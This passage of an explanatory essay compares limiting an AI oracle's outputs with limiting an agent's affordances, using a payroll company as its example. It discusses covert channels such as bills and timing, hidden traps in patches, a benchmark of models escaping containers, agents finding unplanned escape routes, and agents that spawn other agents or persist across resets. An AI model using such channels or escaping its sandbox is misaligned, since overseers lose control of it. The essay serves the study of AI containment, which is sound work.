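| Agent works in a sandbox | A patch and test results | A copy of the program and invented records | The programmer who accepts the patch | Hidden code diverts wages, or the agent breaks out |
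| Agent works on the live system | Anything the network can carry | Real records, the bank and the internet | The harness, or a second model, while the agent works | Theft of wages and of everyone's bank details |

### Information and reach

The amount of information a system can send is separate from its reach, meaning how much can change as a result. Suppose the company connects a yes/no oracle directly to its bank, so that "yes" releases the month's wages. If it has 400 employees and the average wage is £2,500, a one-bit answer releases £1 million. An agent that writes a gigabyte of test logs to a disk nobody reads sends 8 billion bits and changes almost nothing.

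Each output a system can choose leads to some loss, and the worst case is the largest of those losses. Limiting information removes some outputs, while limiting reach reduces the loss from those that remain. The company's oracle has only two outputs left, so cutting its information further would make it useless. But if the bank holds back anything more than 2% above last month's total until a person approves it, the oracle can overpay by at most about £20,000 while still giving a one-bit answer.

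An oracle can leak secrets even through answers that change nothing. A salary between zero and £127,000, rounded to the nearest £1,000, has 128 possible values, so it can be encoded in 7 bits. An oracle that names two files sends 8 bits, enough to reveal one person's salary to a reader who knows the encoding.

In *Reachability, Not Observation*, a paper on containing systems whose connections change, Takashita (2026) suggests that many containment problems share one underlying quantity, the number of bits that can cross a boundary in a given period. This measure works well for secrets. But the oracle that releases the wages sends only one bit a month, so a company that measured bits alone would rate it among its safest systems.

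### How each limit handles the main risks

The table compares a limit on the output channel with a limit on affordances, assuming that the company applies only one of them.

| Risk | Limit on the output channel | Limit on affordances |
|---|---|---|
| Bad advice | Short answers are easier to check, but can still be wrong | Little help, although an agent can test its work in a sandbox |
| Persuasion | Strong for fixed answers, weak for free text | Little help if people read what the agent writes |
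| Accidental damage | Strong, since a person carries out each step | Confines damage to what the agent may change |
| Injected instructions | An attacker can only change one permitted answer to another | An attacker gains whatever access the agent has |
| Data theft | Caps how much can leave, but rarely at zero | Strong if the agent has no secrets or no way to send them |
| Misuse by the user | Weak if the user can ask many questions | Weak if the user sets the limits |
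| Accumulation over time | Bits add up over many answers | Saved files, messages and scheduled tasks add up |
| Boundary failure | The limit on answers no longer protects anyone | The agent can use whatever lies outside |

Restricting an oracle's output or an agent's affordances does little to prevent bad advice, because an oracle can give a wrong answer in the permitted format and an agent can write a bad patch inside a secure sandbox. The experiments that held AI to human length and speed showed that free text is still persuasive at modest lengths. An agent that can email the payroll manager can also try to persuade them, whatever else its sandbox blocks.

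The two approaches differ most when a complaint contains injected instructions. An attacker who hijacks the oracle that names files can make the programmer open the wrong file, while one who hijacks the agent on the live system can use the company's bank credentials. Typed outputs between models give agents some of the oracle's protection, but a false answer can still cause a real payment if the program that receives it has enough access.

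### A complete list of channels

A company that limits an oracle's answers assumes it knows which answers are harmless and how people will use them. A company that limits an agent's affordances assumes that each tool does only what its description covers, and that the settings are what the staff believe they are. Both companies also assume they know every way the system can affect the outside world.

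In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) explained why that last assumption is hard to meet. He described a customer who runs somebody else's program, which he called a service, on private data. The service might do its job badly, or it might leak the data to the service's owner. The customer can find evidence of bad work in the results but usually sees no sign of a leak.

Lampson listed the ways he could think of for a service to leak data. A service with a memory could keep the data until its owner next used it. It could write a file that its owner would later collect, or send a message to another program. It could encode data in the bill, since the owner must receive a copy. He called routes that nobody intended to carry information at all "covert channels". For example, a service could vary how heavily it uses the computer, and another program on the same machine could detect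 the changes in speed.

The payroll oracle could leak information through its bill. If an AI company charges by the amount of computing each answer takes, and a bill can be anything from £0.00 to £10.23, there are 1,024 possible amounts. The bill can then carry 10 bits, more than twice as many as the answer, so someone at the company could learn more from the bill than the programmer learns from the answer.

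Lampson proposed letting the customer determine what goes into such channels. With a fixed price per question, the program can't leak information through the bill. The operating system would also have to keep the program's effect on the computer's speed to a pattern the customer had chosen, perhaps by slowing the program down. Lampson expected this to take substantial resources, and suggested that a customer who could tolerate a small leak might cap its rate instead.

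Lampson also saw that if a confined program calls another program that the customer doesn't trust, that program must be confined too. An agent calls other programs all the time, so the payroll company has to ask the same question about each tool that Lampson asked about the service. An oracle calls none, so it has fewer channels, but they still include the bill, the timing of the answer and the computer's load.

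Lampson wrote that the number of channels in an operating system was "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite". A designer had to find and block every one, although Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could identify them all in even a moderately complex system.

Since then, researchers have proved that some systems have no leaks of particular kinds. As *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) explains, earlier proofs showed that programs on seL4, a small operating-system kernel, can't leak data through any storage the kernel knows about. Those proofs don't cover timing. Processors keep recently used data in fast memory, so one program's activity can change how quickly the next one runs.

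Buckley and colleagues developed a way to extend the proofs to timing. The kernel gives programs separate parts of the shared memory caches and resets the rest of the processor's stored state before switching between programs. It also makes every reset take the same time, because a variable delay would itself be a channel. Their method assumes a single processor core and excludes physical signals such as heat and power use. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) reports that the effort to prove that seL4 prevents timing leaks still depends entirely on a new set of guarantees about the hardware.

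Commercial cloud services now use similar proofs. Amazon Science's *EC2's formally verified "isolation engine" provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* describes 330,000 lines of machine-checked mathematics about the component that keeps virtual machines apart. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, still tests the parts of its system that the proof doesn't cover. A payroll company that rents such a machine gets a much stronger boundary than ordinary testing could provide, but the proof doesn't show whether the company has put its bank password inside the machine.

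### What the computability result proves

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, seem to rule out both approaches. They proved that no single procedure can examine every possible program and always determine correctly whether running it would harm people. The proof goes by contradiction:

1. Suppose there is such a procedure, called Harm.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and then, if T ever finishes, does something harmful.
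3. The new program harms people exactly when T finishes.
4. By examining the new program, Harm would therefore determine whether T finishes.
5. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program and input. Harm therefore cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligence could run any program and that its input could be as complex as the state of the world. They call such a machine "containable" if some control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and otherwise lets it act. The strategy needs Harm to make that decision, so it can't work in every case.

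This definition of containment requires a strategy that stops every harmful program and lets every harmless one run, which is much stricter than what a sandbox or a low-bandwidth oracle has to achieve. A sandbox without bank credentials prevents all payments, including harmless ones, without predicting anything about the agent. The company that uses the file-naming oracle doesn't need to predict which file the oracle will name either, since it can consider all 16 answers beforehand.

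The theorem also concerns all programs at once. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, compares it with the fact that no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, although people can still prove particular ones, such as Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers routinely prove things about particular programs, and can write programs to make this easier. CSER adds that even a very capable AI need not run arbitrary programs, because the problems people want it to solve aren't arbitrary.

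Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They argue that proof methods work only for restricted programs and inputs, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change could not be restricted in this way. They accept that approximate checks are possible, but with some chance of error. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues propose building the guarantee into the AI's architecture from the start instead of testing an arbitrary finished model. This would include a guarantee that the AI always stops after finitely many steps.

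The result matters more for the person who accepts a patch, because that person has to judge a program. Pérez-Acle (2026) shows in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* that a gatekeeper can catch any program that breaks a prohibition if the gatekeeper runs it for long enough, but that no checkable set of rules can clear every program that never breaks one.

A payroll repair could also search for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and send the wages to a stranger if it finds one. The repair would be harmless only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had proved or disproved when Pérez-Acle wrote. A sensible reviewer would still reject it at once, because payroll doesn't require searching for primes.

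Pérez-Acle's positive result covers this kind of reviewer. The reviewer needs a checkable list that includes everything the company must accept and nothing it must refuse, but doesn't have to classify every program. Some harmless programs will be missing from the list. For example, the payroll company might accept only patches that change numbers in the table of overtime rates and reject all others, including many good ones. If the fault is somewhere else, a programmer has to repair it by hand.

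A time limit also makes the question answerable. If a program may run for at most a million steps, a gatekeeper can run it in isolation for that long and see what it does. Pérez-Acle proved that a checker that is always right can't do much better than this on every program. The company could run the repaired program on a copy of each month's data and compare the payments before sending any money, though a clean result would cover only that month's data.

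Pérez-Acle tested how often a quicker check would fail by generating 2.2 million random short programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, which had 24 instructions, testing the first eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, and testing 16 steps missed 2.9%. Testing 128 steps missed none at any program length. Pérez-Acle also wrote programs that worked out what a particular checker would conclude and then did the opposite. These defeated every checker that took less than the full time. The random programs are a reasonable stand-in for accidents, and the designed ones for a hostile AI that knows how the company reviews its patches.

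### What the reachability paper measures

Takashita's paper deals with the more practical mistake of judging what a system can reach by its current connections. The payroll server might open its connection to the bank only on the last day of the month. An engineer who inspects it on the 10th will find no route to the bank, but an agent still running on the 30th will have one.

Takashita simulated an extreme version with 16,384 computers, each connected to one other at a time, in a pattern that repeats every 14 steps. For 13 of the 14 steps, no connection links the two halves of the network, so a defender who looks at a random moment will usually conclude that they are separate. Yet an intruder that spreads along the live connections captures 99% of the computers within 14 steps, and a defender would have to block 8,192 connections to keep the halves apart permanently.

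The huge gap in the simulation comes from a design that deliberately rotates its connections. Most networks don't have such a gap. In records of the internet's large-scale connections, changes over two years at most doubled the number of links a defender would need to block, compared with a typical day.

The paper's software test is closer to the payroll problem. Takashita had written a trading application in which an AI component must never place an order. An existing check searched the component's code for a list of forbidden names, but the listed name for placing an order appeared nowhere in the program, and the functions that placed orders were not on the list. Takashita replaced this check with one that traces every chain of calls from the places where outside input arrives. The old check caught two of the eight holes planted to test the checks, and the new one caught all eight.

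The new check also had gaps. When Takashita tried it on a note-taking application, it found only three of the 11 exposed functions that could reach something dangerous. It did not account for two programming features that the trading application never used. Lampson's doubt about finding every channel also applies to the tools that look for channels.

Takashita also asked a commercial coding agent to list its own tools and sort them by ten kinds of effect, such as writing files or contacting a person. It had 143 tools, of which 43 were visible at the start of the session. For five of the ten effects, removing every tool named for the effect didn't prevent it, because the agent could still produce it through the shell. The shell lacked the credentials needed for the other five. Withholding the bank password would therefore restrict the payroll agent more than deleting a tool called "send payment".

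Six of the ten kinds of effect could outlast a reset of the agent, including saved code, sent messages and tasks scheduled for later, and removing the network tools ruled out none of them. Lampson put memory first in his list of leaks and required a confined program to keep nothing from one use to the next. An oracle that names a file can meet that requirement quite easily, but an agent that repairs software has to leave the repair behind, because that is what the company wants.

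One of those lasting effects is starting other agents. Suppose each agent tries to start eight more and the harness approves each request independently. If it approves fewer than one in eight (12.5%), the population eventually dies out. In Takashita's simulations, the population never reached 100,000 agents at an approval rate of about 11%, but it did in 21% of runs at about 14%. Refusing most requests is therefore not always enough, but a cap on the total number of agents works at any approval rate.

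These measurements come from Takashita's own applications and from one session with one agent, which classified its tools from their descriptions. The inventory doesn't cover the permission checks that may block individual calls, so it may list effects that the tools could produce but the harness would have blocked.

### How the limits fare as models improve

Choosing one file from a list of 16 conveys 4 bits, however capable the oracle is. The programmer's check doesn't get harder, since the fault is either in the named file or not. A more capable oracle may find better uses for the bill or the timing of its answers, so the company has more reason to close those channels. A limit on free text becomes less effective as the oracle improves, because a better writer may need fewer words to persuade someone. Limits on patches also become less effective, because a more capable system can hide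 a trap that an earlier model would have made obvious.

Agents can directly test the boundary that confines them. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) measured how well models break out of containers with known weaknesses. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, put each container inside a virtual machine so that an agent that got out would still be confined. They set 18 tasks at five levels of difficulty and told the agents to escape, but not what the weakness was.

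The largest models usually succeeded at the two easiest levels, which include common configuration mistakes. At the middle level, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts, and no model succeeded at the two hardest. Claude Mythos Preview, one of several models released within two months of publication, did so well that the public version of the test could no longer measure progress. The newer models had 40 times the token budget, so better models account for only part of the improvement.

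More computing also helped the original models, and many attempts cost only about a dollar. An agent with a 40% chance of exploiting a particular weakness would succeed at least once in five independent attempts 92% of the time. Marchand and colleagues planted every weakness themselves, so the results don't show how often an agent would escape from a correctly configured, up-to-date container. But while they were building the test, agents found four ways out that they hadn't planned. The researchers closed those routes and kept checking the records of successful escapes for others.

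An agent with live credentials may be able to cause harm without breaching its boundary. A more capable model can do more with the same permission, as the AI Security Institute found when its agents used ordinary internet access against real people. The payroll company would therefore have to review an agent's permissions whenever it changed the model, even if nobody had edited the settings.

More capable models can also strengthen the boundary. Katsura (2026), in *Combining Agentic AI and Lightweight Formal Methods To Find Bugs*, reports that an AI agent found four previously unknown bugs in a production *hypervisor*, the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart. Some of the bugs could have leaked data from a virtual machine. The work took less than a month of a person's time and an ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscription. Sandbox developers can run such a search before release,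 but the payroll company benefits only if it installs the fixes before its own agent finds the same bugs.
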